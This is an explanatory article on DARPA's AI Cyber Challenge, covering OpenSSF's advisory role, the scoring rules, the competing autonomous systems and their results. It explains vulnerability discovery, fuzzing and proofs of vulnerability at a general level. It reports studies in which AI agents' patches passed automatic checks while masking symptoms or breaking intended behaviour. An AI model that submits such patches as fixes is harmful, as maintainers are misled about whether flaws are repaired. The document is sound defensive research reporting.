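# OpenSSF and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

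## What was the AI Cyber Challenge, and what did OpenSSF do in it?

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a competition in which teams built autonomous systems to find and repair security flaws in open-source software. DARPA, the US defence research agency, announced it in August 2023 and held the final in August 2025. ARPA-H, the equivalent agency for health research, joined as a partner in March 2024. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) was an adviser to the competition from its launch. OpenSSF is a cross-industry body within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other shared software projects.

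Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use and change. DARPA (2023), citing the Linux Foundation, reported that it is in roughly 80% of modern software stacks, the layers of programs that run phones, cars, power grids and factories. Volunteers write much of it. A project's maintainers handle bug reports, review changes and release new versions, usually with little money for security work. In *Hack to the Future*, an article for OpenSSF, Woeste calls open source drastically underfunded infrastructure. Tools that only report bugs add to the maintainers' work, so DARPA asked for systems that also supply fixes.

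### One flaw, from discovery to repair

For the final, the organisers added faulty code to a copy of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. When a web server answers a request, it sends headers, short labelled lines of information, before the content. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *AIxCC curl details* (2025) that the added code copied the value of one header into a 64-byte buffer, a reserved stretch of memory. If a server sends a 100-byte value, the last 36 bytes land in whatever memory comes next. This error, called a buffer overflow, can crash the program, and an attacker can sometimes take control of it by carefully choosing the overflowing bytes. Mistakes that an attacker can exploit are called vulnerabilities.

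Fuzzing is a common automatic way to find such mistakes. A fuzzer runs the target program on a very large number of generated inputs and keeps those that make it fail. The fuzzer produces only raw bytes, so it needs a harness, a small program that passes those bytes to the code under test, here as though they were a server's reply. An overflow may do no visible damage at first, so developers build the target with a sanitizer, which adds checks that make the program report an error when it writes outside a buffer. The reply with the overlong header is then a proof of vulnerability (PoV), because anyone can feed it to the harness and reproduce the crash. A patch is the change to the source code that removes the flaw, for instance by rejecting values that do not fit. Deleting the code that handles the header would also stop the crash, so a patch must also pass tests that check whether the program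 still does what it should.

A cyber reasoning system (CRS) carries out this whole sequence without human help. Much of the technology for finding flaws already existed. OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped find and fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,200 projects by June 2024, according to Google (2024). DARPA wanted to test how much large language models (LLMs), which can read code and write both inputs and patches, would add.

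DARPA had already run a contest for cyber reasoning systems, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Its targets were binaries (programs already compiled into machine code) that the organisers wrote for the contest. They ran on DECREE, a platform that DARPA (2014) described as incompatible with any other software in the world. In the 2016 final, seven machines spent more than eight hours patching flawed programs and looking for weaknesses in their opponents' systems. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won first place (DARPA, 2016). AIxCC dropped the attacks on opponents and gave entrants the source code of real projects written in C and Java. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of AIxCC whose authors include the leader of the winning team, names the supply of LLMs as the other main difference.

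### Schedule, prizes and sponsors

DARPA announced AIxCC on 9 August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. It first planned a qualifying round, a semifinal for up to 20 teams and a final for up to five. In December 2023 it merged the qualifying round into the semifinal and raised the maximum number of finalists to seven. The semifinal was scheduled for August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker conference also in Las Vegas.

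The prize fund grew as the format changed. At the launch, the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) put it at $18.5 million. That sum is consistent with five semifinal prizes of $2 million each and $8.5 million for the final, the amount DARPA (2025) later confirmed for that round. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge Opens Registration, Adds $4 Million in Prizes* (2023) sets out two changes that added $11 million, bringing the total to $29.5 million. Two more semifinal prizes added $4 million, and a Small Business Track with up to seven prizes of $1 million each added $7 million. The new track replaced one that DARPA had meant to fund through its small-business research programme, so part of the increase replaced money already planned for participants.

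DARPA (2024) named the seven small businesses in March 2024, after a government panel had scored their proposals on criteria including feasibility, technical soundness and plans for open release. Four of them later reached the final: Trail of Bits, Shellphish, Lacrosse and 42-b3yond-6ug. ARPA-H joined ten days after the seven were named, and DARPA (2024) reported that it would commit a further $20 million to reward top performers and help bring the resulting tools into medical devices and hospital systems. The published prize total reflected little of this money and was still $29.5 million that August. After the final, the two agencies added $1.4 million for teams that used their systems on real infrastructure software, which would bring the total to $30.9 million. Woeste gives a total of $30.5 million, which matches neither figure, and does not itemise it.

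Four AI companies supplied models, computing and expertise. For the semifinal, each team had $5,000 in LLM credits from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, plus credits from Microsoft for its Azure cloud. For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support and each donated $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Microsoft advised the organisers and participants. Google's engineers also helped design the challenges and tried the format themselves before the semifinal.

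### The semifinal of August 2024

Google engineers built a cyber reasoning system (CRS) that relied mainly on established techniques and tried it on DARPA's sample challenge, a flaw in the Linux kernel. Hours of fuzzing did not readily expose the flaw unless the engineers supplied starting inputs close to one that triggered it, because the input format was complicated and each run was slow. After finding a crashing input, a CRS also had to give a "proof of understanding" by identifying the change that had introduced the flaw and the sanitizer error that the input would trigger. To repair the flaw, Google proposed undoing that change, then restoring parts of it until the tests passed and the input no longer caused a crash. Google called this a brute-force approach with no comprehension of the code, and suggested that competitors use LLMs to write better starting inputs and propose patches.

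Under the draft scoring rules for the semifinal, systems earned separate points for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. An accuracy multiplier then lowered the score of any system that submitted large numbers of guesses, and a diversity multiplier favoured systems that handled several classes of vulnerability. DARPA published the draft in December 2023 and invited technical comments for a month.

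The organisers ran every entry on the same altered copies of five projects: the Linux kernel, the web server Nginx, the database engine SQLite3, the automation server Jenkins, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. They had planted 59 synthetic vulnerabilities (flaws made for the contest) in these copies. Sources differ on the number of entrants. DARPA (2024) reported nearly 40 systems and Trail of Bits (2024) reported 39 teams, while Zhang and colleagues and Woeste both give 42, which has since become the usual count.

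In the semifinal, the systems together found 22 of the 59 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 15, eleven in C code and four in Java. They found at least one vulnerability in each of the five projects and patched at least one in four of them. An average patch took two hours, according to *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that Andrew Carney, the contest's programme manager, presented at the final. DARPA's 2025 release describes the semifinal's 25% patch rate as a share of the vulnerabilities that teams had identified, but Carney's figures show that it is a share of all 59. The systems patched about two thirds of the 22 they found. Because these results are pooled, any single system may have done much worse. The budgets were also small; on OpenSSF's *What’s in the SOSS?* podcast, Carney put the total for computing at a few hundred dollars.

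Atlantis, Team Atlanta's CRS, also found a flaw in SQLite that nobody had planted. The team's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* traces it to SQLite's text search code. A user who sets up a search table can add options, each with a name and a value. The code read the list two items at a time and assumed that a value always followed a name. If the user left out the last value, SQLite read one position past the end of the list, found an empty address there and crashed. Atlantis took about 15 minutes to build the program and to write and check a patch that tests whether the value exists. The team also gave the problem to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an LLM from Anthropic, in a single simple prompt. The model's patch prevented the crash, but SQLite still read past the end of the list. SQLite's maintainers wrote their own fix, which in its last version rejects any list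 with an odd number of items.

Team Atlanta concedes that human researchers might call the bug trivial, and the bug earned no points because previously unknown flaws did not count. But Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities, said the discovery inspired it to test an AI agent on SQLite. The agent found an exploitable memory error.

To qualify for the final, a team had to find vulnerabilities in more than one class, according to the contest's official site, AIxCC. Seven teams advanced and received $2 million each: Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits, Theori, Shellphish, Lacrosse, 42-b3yond-6ug and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain. Zhang and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the semifinal that the organisers fixed for the final. A system could score for a patch only if it had produced its own PoV, which put systems that were better at repair than discovery at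 a disadvantage. Each project also had its own set-up, which required a lot of engineering, so the final used the common OSS-Fuzz format instead.

### OpenSSF as "challenge advisor"

DARPA and OpenSSF called OpenSSF a "challenge advisor" from the launch, but its role changed. OpenSSF was at first meant to guide the teams. In December 2023, DARPA said it would work with OpenSSF to design challenge projects modeled on published vulnerabilities in real software. By March 2024, DARPA's description of the role also included helping to move the finished systems into real use.

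OpenSSF set up a project for the work called GaiaCS, short for "generative AI and autonomy for cybersecurity". In December 2023, OpenSSF (2023) announced that it had brought in two specialists in AI red teaming, which means attacking AI systems to test them. Will Pearce had led AI red teams at Nvidia and Microsoft. Nick Landers had directed research at the security companies Silent Break Security and NetSPI. Both had built capture-the-flag contests, in which players compete to solve security problems. David A. Wheeler supported them. He was already OpenSSF's director of open source supply chain security and taught secure software development at George Mason University.

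According to the same announcement, OpenSSF wanted the contest's projects, tools and research released as open source wherever possible. It also wanted the scoring and the competition systems to undergo "rigorous adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts to defeat or exploit them) so that a good score would be meaningful outside the contest. It planned to give the teams constructive feedback, publish supporting material to encourage a wider range of approaches, and urge people to enter.

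Open release is the aim with the clearest result. DARPA required every finalist to publish its system under a recognised open-source licence as a condition of taking the prize money and competing in the final. Wheeler (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, pointed out this rule to a security mailing list and disclosed his own part in the programme. However, neither DARPA nor Wheeler credits OpenSSF with proposing the rule.

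There is less evidence for OpenSSF's adversarial testing. Zhang and colleagues describe internal tests of the infrastructure and three unscored rehearsal rounds with the finalists, but they do not mention OpenSSF in their account of the contest's design. The foundation may have tested the scoring in private, but in later accounts of its role it describes giving the organisers advice and feedback.

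Accounts conflict on whether OpenSSF gave the teams feedback during the competition. In its release after the final, DARPA thanked OpenSSF for giving expertise to organisers and participants throughout. Jeff Diecks, who leads OpenSSF's work on AIxCC, said on OpenSSF's *What’s in the SOSS?* (2026) that the foundation advised the organisers but did not interact with the teams, to protect the integrity of the contest. OpenSSF had to introduce itself to each team after the final. Diecks's account is more credible because it is specific, comes from the person who ran the work, and gives OpenSSF a smaller role than DARPA's does. The teams therefore seem to have received the feedback promised in 2023 only after the contest ended.

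OpenSSF's clearest contribution was connecting the organisers with the maintainers. *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI's Potential* (Diecks, 2024) describes its second-year role as a liaison and invites maintainers to propose their projects as challenges for the final. After the final, OpenSSF reported that it had held monthly meetings with open-source leaders, where the planners gathered maintainers' views. It says these meetings helped the organisers design a contest that valued patching bugs over merely finding them. Diecks adds that OpenSSF had told the organisers for about two years to reward systems that do not make maintainers' lives harder.

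DARPA's statements support the partnership more firmly than they support OpenSSF's influence on the emphasis on patching. Carney called the work with the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF "a huge piece" of the effort, though he was speaking as a guest on OpenSSF's podcast. In *AIxCC* (2025), an episode of DARPA's own podcast, he attributed the emphasis on patching to the scale of the problem and the gap in automated repair, without mentioning OpenSSF. DARPA had already asked for systems that both find and fix flaws when it launched the challenge in August 2023, so the meetings can at most have increased the weight given to repair, which in the final earned up to three times as many points as a proof of vulnerability (PoV).

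## How did the final work, and why did Team Atlanta win?

The scored round of the final opened on 26 June 2025. For about 143 hours, the seven finalists' CRSs worked without human help on 53 challenges, each a version of a real C or Java project. Only 48 counted towards the score, because the other five had no harnesses and were used for research. Each team had $85,000 of Azure cloud computing and $50,000 of LLM credits. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers shut the teams out of their own cloud accounts when the round began, so nobody could restart a system that had crashed. A CRS could reach only the competition's servers, approved LLM services and the files it needed to build the projects. If it overspent either budget, its later submissions earned no points.

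The teams had practised in three unscored rounds between April and June. According to *ATLANTIS*, the technical report on Team Atlanta's system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the first round had two challenges and a combined budget of $30,000 per team, and the third had 30 challenges and $80,000. In the final, a CRS could receive up to eight challenges at once.

### Four kinds of work

The organisers based the tasks on events in ordinary software development. In a full scan, which represented a new release, a CRS had 12 hours to search the whole codebase. In a delta scan, which represented a proposed change, it had six hours to find the flaws that the change introduced or exposed. An exposed flaw could be in old code, such as a vulnerable function that was unreachable until a change to the settings switched it on. The scored challenges were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. For one curl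 task, the organisers wrote code to support an entire new protocol, according to *AIxCC curl details*.

During the round, the organisers also sent out 13 SARIF reports, which are warnings from static analysis (examining code without running it) in a standard file format. Five were false, and a CRS had to judge whether each was valid. A CRS could also submit a bundle linking the PoV, patch and SARIF report for one vulnerability, which spares a maintainer from working out which fix goes with which crash.

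The final also corrected the semifinal's two design faults. A CRS no longer needed its own PoV to score with a patch. The organisers tested each patch against every known PoV for the vulnerability, including those from rival teams, and awarded points only if the patch stopped them all. This exposed patches that blocked one crashing input but let others through. The OSS-Fuzz format replaced the semifinal's separate set-ups with standard commands for building and running every project.

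### How the points worked

All points except those for bundles depended directly on speed, through a time multiplier τ:

τ = 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × total time)

It falls steadily from 1 at the start of a challenge to 0.5 at the deadline. For a SARIF report, timing starts when the organisers send it.

| Submission | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 × τ | The crash is reproducible |
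| Patch | 6 × τ | It fixes at least one known vulnerability and passes the tests |
| SARIF assessment | 1 × τ | The verdict is right |
| Bundle | ½ × (PoV points + patch points) + b | Every link is right |

The first part of the bundle formula applies only if the bundle contains both a PoV and a patch. The term b is 1 for correctly linking a SARIF report to a PoV, 2 for linking it to a patch and 3 for linking it to both. A perfect, immediate bundle is worth 7 points. A wrong link makes the bundle's value negative. Zhang and colleagues give −7 as the lowest possible value, but DARPA's formula sets b to zero when a link is wrong, so the lowest is −4.

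An accuracy multiplier then scales the total for each challenge:

challenge score = AM × (PoVs + patches + SARIF assessments + bundles), where AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of counted submissions that were accurate. PoVs that caused no crash, patches that fixed nothing, redundant patches, wrong verdicts and wrong bundles all lowered it. Duplicate PoVs did not lower it, and neither did patches that built correctly but failed the project's tests, since developers routinely revise a fix after a failed test.

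Suppose a CRS finds one vulnerability in a 12-hour full scan. It submits a PoV after three hours, when τ is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875, and earns 1.75 points. It submits a working patch after six hours, when τ is 0.75, and earns 4.5. Bundling the two adds half their sum, 3.125, for a total of 9.375. Without the patch, it would have earned only 1.75. If the CRS had submitted one useless patch as well as the working one, r would be 3/4 and the multiplier 0.996, and the score would fall to 9.34. With nine useless patches, r would be 3/12 and the multiplier 0.684, and the score would fall to 6.4. The scoring therefore penalized large-scale guessing much more than a few mistakes.

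### From a flaw to a submission

For the overflowing header in curl, a CRS would begin with the changed lines, because all the curl challenges were delta scans. It would build the program with its harnesses and sanitizers and start several fuzzers in parallel. Random changes to an input rarely produce a well-formed server reply, so six of the seven teams used LLMs to create better starting inputs, usually by having the model write a short Python script that generates them. Five teams also had LLM agents (models that can call tools and act on the results) read the code and write a PoV directly. When an agent's attempt failed, the fuzzers could still use it as a starting point, because an input that nearly reaches the overflow may need only a small change.

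Once an input crashes the program, the CRS runs it again to confirm the crash. In a delta scan, it should also check that the old version does not crash. To find duplicates, it then compares the stack trace (the list of functions that were running at the time) with those of earlier crashes. For example, a 100-byte header and a 200-byte header may both crash curl through the same flaw, which needs only one patch.

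A patching agent receives the crash report, searches the code and writes a change, such as a check on the header's length. Four teams used a separate agent to find the root cause. The CRS then rebuilds curl and replays the PoV. Six of the seven systems also ran the project's tests. If the patch fails, the agent uses the result in its next attempt. Before submitting, four of the systems looked for the smallest set of patches covering all their PoVs, because redundant patches reduced accuracy. The CRS then submits the patch and bundles it with the PoV.

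### Three leading designs and four others

Team Atlanta, whose members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH, built Atlantis as a group of largely independent systems. One searched C code, another searched Java and a third, Atlantis-Multilang, handled both. Team Atlanta deliberately gave them different weaknesses so that if one failed on a project, another might still work. The C system modified programs heavily as it compiled them and used LLMs sparingly, while Multilang left the build mostly alone and relied on LLMs much more. The cautious build worked well, and Kim and colleagues attribute 84 of the 118 verified PoVs in the surviving, incomplete logs to Multilang. For repair, Atlantis similarly used eight patching agents with different designs and stopped as soon as one produced a valid patch.

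Trail of Bits divided the work into small problems and chose a technique for each. *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), the team's DEF CON talk, advised against expecting LLMs to do things they are not good at. The team's system, Buttercup, ran the standard OSS-Fuzz fuzzers and used LLMs to supply inputs, reach untested functions and look for flaws that fuzzing might miss. Its patching agents passed work to one another in a largely fixed order, from finding the root cause to choosing a strategy to writing the code. The team avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it expected mid-tier ones to handle well-defined tasks.

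Theori built RoboDuck around LLM agents and kept fuzzing as a backup. The system first collected suspected bugs from Infer, a static analyser, and from LLMs that read the code. About 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false in this set-up, so Theori (2025) filtered the suspected bugs in two stages. An LLM gave each one a quick score for about a tenth of a cent, then an agent investigated at most the top fifth for about 50 cents each. Bugs that passed both stages went to a PoV agent and a patching agent at the same time, which saved time and let RoboDuck prepare a patch without ever producing a crash. Zhang and colleagues found agents for crafting PoVs in five of the seven systems, although Theori wrote that no other team had chosen to craft them directly with LLMs.

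The team all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain also put LLMs first. Its FuzzingBrain had 23 strategies in a simple framework, and AI wrote over 90% of the code. Shellphish's Artiphishell was much more elaborate, with 53 components. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), one component used LLMs to write descriptions of input formats and refine them as fuzzing progressed. BugBuster, from 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on conventional fuzzing and program analysis to find bugs. Lacrosse updated a CRS that was almost ten years old and used several LLMs to analyse and patch the code.

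### The result

DARPA awarded prizes to the top three teams. The scores before penalties in this table are sums of the components on Carney's slides.

| Team | Before accuracy penalties | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393.2 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 227.0 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 167.2 | 153.7 | none |
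| Shellphish | 136.0 | 135.9 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.4 | 105.0 | none |
| Lacrosse | 10.7 | 9.6 | none |

Patches and bundles account for about four fifths of Team Atlanta's 173-point lead over Trail of Bits. To earn those points, a system had to complete the whole sequence repeatedly, and most of the other systems could not keep doing so for six days.

The main evidence on why Team Atlanta won comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, who had access to the competition database and all seven codebases. The study has conflicts of interest. Taesoo Kim, the leader of Team Atlanta, started and directed it, and ARPA-H and a gift from the team helped pay for it. The co-authors include members of two other finalist teams and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that ran the contest for DARPA. However, the study reports Atlantis's failures as well as its rivals', and its main finding, that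 stability explains most of the gap in scores, is less flattering to Team Atlanta than a claim of better technology would be.

The organisers divided the round into seven phases. Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive early on, but Buttercup's score levelled off after the third phase and RoboDuck's after the fourth. The likely trigger was Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. Its 47 compiled harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each, roughly a terabyte in total, enough to fill the disks of a system that did not manage its storage carefully. RoboDuck may also have failed to clean up finished jobs, since its logs show it working on first-phase challenges during the third phase. Zhang and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses because each team chose which logs to send to the organisers.

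The teams traced other failures to more specific causes. After Lacrosse's central scheduler ran out of memory, the system produced nothing except more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability. Because of a bug in BugBuster's submission code, 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points. The team earned 70.4 points for discovery, second only to Team Atlanta, but just 14.2 for patches. Shellphish set its LLM budget incorrectly. Atlantis also failed, silently, on every challenge based on Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, but it kept scoring on other projects in all seven phases.

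Atlantis's architecture probably helped Team Atlanta win. Atlantis gave each challenge its own group of machines, so one that ran out of disk space or memory was less likely to affect the others. RoboDuck ran all its jobs from one central process and sent the heavy work to a fixed pool of machines. Team Atlanta was also lucky. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that Atlantis would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, a rule meant to protect the harnesses. In the team's last test, the organisers' project names all contained "ossfuzz", and with names like these the rule would have blocked every patch. The team later learned that the final's projects did not use that prefix.

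Theori lost second place to Trail of Bits because of accuracy. It led by 7 points before penalties and finished 8.7 behind. Only 44% of its submissions were correct, compared with 89% for Trail of Bits. Theori's system, RoboDuck, was one of three that submitted patches without a PoV, and Trail of Bits understood from an interview that Theori allowed up to two of these for each patch with a PoV. Team Atlanta, which had the same ability but switched it off, counted three correct patches that Theori produced without a PoV. Those could have earned at most 18 points, while Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions of all kinds. Patches without a PoV were probably not the only cause of that loss, since Zhang and colleagues trace most of the errors to bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges and suspect poor removal of duplicates.

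DARPA applied the accuracy multiplier to each challenge separately, so Theori lost 7.2% of its points and finished with 210.7. Team Atlanta calculated a multiplier of 0.904 from Theori's overall accuracy. If DARPA had applied that to the whole contest, Theori would have finished with about 205 points.

The ranking is therefore a poor guide to technical ability. A high score shows that a system's methods worked, but a low one may be due to weak methods, a full disk or a risky strategy. RoboDuck earned the most points for PoVs in Java, ahead of Atlantis, even though it stopped making progress partway through. It had also come first in the semifinal, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round* (2024).

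Zhang and colleagues also tested how sophisticated a system had to be to solve the challenges. They ran ordinary parallel fuzzing for up to six hours per harness, and separately gave a simple patching agent a working PoV for each vulnerability. Fuzzing found about half of the 63 vulnerabilities they counted, and the agent patched about half. Many of the flaws that fuzzing could find were in Wireshark and other projects from the third phase onwards, when several rivals had stalled and Atlantis built most of its lead. The researchers conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. They based this estimate on laboratory tests, in which neither tool had to share machines among many challenges or select what to submit.

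The final also scored each system only once, so a single fault could change a team's place. In the second practice round, a filename that was too long had stopped Buttercup after three challenges. When Trail of Bits later reproduced the round, Buttercup succeeded on every challenge.

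## What did the systems find and fix, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Together, the seven systems found 54 (86%) of the final's 63 synthetic vulnerabilities and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal. DARPA also announced an average patching time of 45 minutes, an average cost of about $152 "per competition task" and 18 real bugs that nobody had planted. The counts of synthetic vulnerabilities hold up well when checked. The time and cost figures measure something narrower than they seem to, and the number of real security flaws is still uncertain.

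### Counting the synthetic vulnerabilities

Early reports give lower percentages because DARPA first counted 70 synthetic vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* and Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* both report 77% found (54 of 70) and 61% patched (43 of 70). DARPA later lowered the total to 63 and corrected its release, although its podcast still used 70 in late September 2025. DARPA attributed the change to further review but gave no details. The organisers settled the list of vulnerabilities only after the round, by grouping the PoVs that triggered the same flaw, so some flaws that first looked separate may have turned out to be one.

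The corrected release wrongly describes 68% as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified". The systems patched 43 of the 54 they identified, which is 80%. The 68% is the share patched of all 63 vulnerabilities.

Both totals combine the results of seven systems, so a vulnerability counts if any one of them found it. In the submission data that Zhang and colleagues published, Atlantis, the best single system, had 43 distinct PoVs and 31 correct patches, and Buttercup had 28 PoVs and 19 patches. Even these numbers may include a few real bugs, which also earned points. A single system is therefore likely to find and fix fewer vulnerabilities than the totals.

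DARPA probably did not measure the average patching time of 45 minutes from the start of a challenge, and may have measured it from when a system found the vulnerability. Carney's slides show about 534 points for patches before accuracy penalties, and the data from Zhang and colleagues imply 99 correct patches, so the average patch earned 5.4 points out of a possible 6. Under the time multiplier, a patch earns 5.4 points when a fifth of the challenge time has passed, which is 72 minutes into a six-hour challenge and 144 minutes into a 12-hour one.

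### What language models added

In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests of simpler tools, plain parallel fuzzing found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. They also tested two patching agents that started from working PoVs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, patched 33 with the 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and MultiRetrieval, one of the patching agents inside Atlantis, patched 31. Together they patched 36 different vulnerabilities.

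The contest systems found 22 vulnerabilities that plain fuzzing missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. By subtraction, fuzzing found two that all seven systems missed, and neither fuzzing nor any system found another seven. The systems fixed 16 vulnerabilities that neither agent could fix, but failed to fix nine that at least one agent fixed. The two agents fixed 36 between them, so the systems fixed 27 of those plus the other 16, for a total of 43, which matches DARPA's figure.

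Zhang and colleagues credit LLMs with most of the 22 extra finds. Their best evidence is that FuzzingBrain, which used only parallel fuzzing and LLMs, found several vulnerabilities that fuzzing alone had missed. However, nobody tested the complete systems without their LLMs. The researchers also accept that longer runs, a different fuzzer or better starting inputs might have raised the 34.

Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans. The changes that contained planted flaws were fairly short, from 163 to 1,407 lines, so an LLM could read the new code, find the flaw and write an input aimed at it. LLMs also coped better with complicated file formats. Triggering one flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, required a valid PDF with an embedded form, which random changes to bytes almost never produce.

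Other flaws could be reached only by inputs that met certain logical conditions. A fuzzer makes progress by keeping inputs that reach new code. If the program first compares the input with a text pattern or decompresses it, the fuzzer gets no sign that a failed input was nearly right. An LLM can read the condition in the source code and write an input that satisfies it.

The flaws planted in curl show a limit of this ability. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, judged all six "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them. Three were null pointer errors, in which the program tries to use memory at address zero, and the organisers had put each in the code for an invented protocol. Two of these three were never triggered by any fuzzer or CRS. The faulty line is easy to see, but an input reaches it only after passing through calculations such as AES encryption,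 which the LLMs kept getting wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the models tools to check such steps.

Stenberg had also heard that the organisers planned to put old, published flaws back into the code, and he wondered why they had not done so for curl. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers wrote most of the contest's vulnerabilities by hand, using old ones as models, because an LLM might have seen a published flaw and its fix during training.

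A single test harness for PDFBox exposed six flaws, of which four made the program hang and two used up its memory. Once a fuzzer hit the easiest flaw, it kept stopping there and could not explore further. The systems also struggled to tell the hangs apart because hangs leave similar traces. A CRS could have patched the first flaw and continued fuzzing, but none tried.

Some failures had simpler causes. One flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, crashes the program only on the second run with the same input. The organisers ran each PoV 100 times by default, but a CRS that ran a valid PoV only once would discard it. A flaw in the video decoder dav1d showed up only with a particular sanitizer, and Buttercup was the only system to handle it.

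### What the $152 measures

Carney's slides define the $152 as the cost per "task success", where a success is a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. A single vulnerability could therefore produce four successes. The slides also give total spending as $359,000, of which $82,000 went on LLMs and the rest on cloud computing. Zhang and colleagues' figures for the seven teams add up to about $355,000.

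Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes. The submission data from Zhang and colleagues imply only about 430 correct submissions after duplicates are removed: 203 PoVs, 99 patches, 38 SARIF assessments and 91 bundles. Duplicates probably explain the gap, although DARPA's definition leaves unclear whether they count. Lacrosse alone sent more than 1,200 PoVs for one vulnerability, which would account for over half of the gap. If so, repeated submissions from a malfunctioning system made the contest look cheaper. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* includes the scoring software, so someone with the event logs could check this.

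| Unit | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| "Task success", as DARPA counted it | about 2,360 (implied) | $152 |
| Correct submission, without duplicates | about 430 | about $830 |
| Distinct synthetic vulnerability found | 54 | about $6,650 |
| Distinct synthetic vulnerability patched | 43 | about $8,350 |

Each row divides the whole $359,000 by one kind of result, so the costs cannot be added together. The last row is the most relevant to someone who wants software repaired, but its figure is too high for a single system because seven teams paid to search the same code. Theori spent about $31,800 and produced 20 correct patches, or roughly $1,600 per patch. Team Atlanta spent about $103,300 and produced 31, or roughly $3,300 per patch.

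All these figures leave out the cost of building the systems. Each finalist received $2 million after the semifinal, and DARPA allowed each another $100,000 of cloud computing for development. The figures also leave out the organisers' work in preparing harnesses and the time a maintainer would need to review a patch. DARPA compared the $152 with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for reported flaws. But companies normally pay bounties for new flaws in real software, while a "task success" could be a correct verdict on a single warning.

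### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can pass all the automatic checks and still be semantically incorrect, meaning it does not properly fix the flaw or it changes the program's intended behavior.

One synthetic flaw was in Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain a symbolic link, a small file that points to another location, and an attacker can make the link point outside the destination folder. A correct patch checks where the link leads and leaves it unchanged. One agent's patch instead turned relative links, which give a location starting from the current folder, into absolute ones, which give the full path. The patch stopped the attack, but an unpacked project with such links would break if the user moved it. The project's tests did not cover this, so the patch passed.

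Zhang and colleagues read the simple agents' patches by hand to find errors of this kind. Of the patches that passed every automatic check, 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) were wrong. The full contest systems mostly did better. By the contest's measure, 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate. The comparison is loose, because the contest also counted redundant patches as inaccurate and relied mainly on PoVs and tests to catch bad ones. The total of 43 counts vulnerabilities for which at least one patch passed the contest's checks, so some of those patches may also be wrong.

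The more accurate systems tested each patch against several PoVs, fuzzed the repaired program or had an LLM review the change. Shellphish's Artiphishell, which fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes, had no inaccurate patches among its 11. Zhang and colleagues think the challenges it patched also contributed to this result.

Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta members at Georgia Tech ran ten combinations of coding agent and model on the same 63 vulnerabilities, using the versions available in February 2026. For each vulnerability, each combination had a crashing input, the crash report and up to three attempts. The team reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand, and a second reviewer checked 456 of them.

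The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier experiment. About 20% of their patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest combination's. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. The team ran each combination only once because the manual review took so much work, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance.

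The reviewers found 145 semantically incorrect patches. The most common fault, found in 55 patches, was changing the program's normal behaviour. Another 38 patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause, for example by enlarging a buffer when the mistake was in the calculation of its size. In 28 patches, the added check was too weak. Some patches had more than one fault.

The team also asked an LLM to choose among patches from different agents. The patches it chose were usually at least as good as those from the best single agent, probably because a clean fix is easy to recognize next to a clumsy one. Adding more than three candidates didn't reliably improve the results.

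In *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, Diecks (2026) cites the review as evidence that people must check AI-written patches before maintainers receive them. He says 20–40% of the 630 patches were wrong, but that is the range across the different combinations, and it counts only patches that passed the automatic checks. The 145 wrong patches are 23% of all 630.

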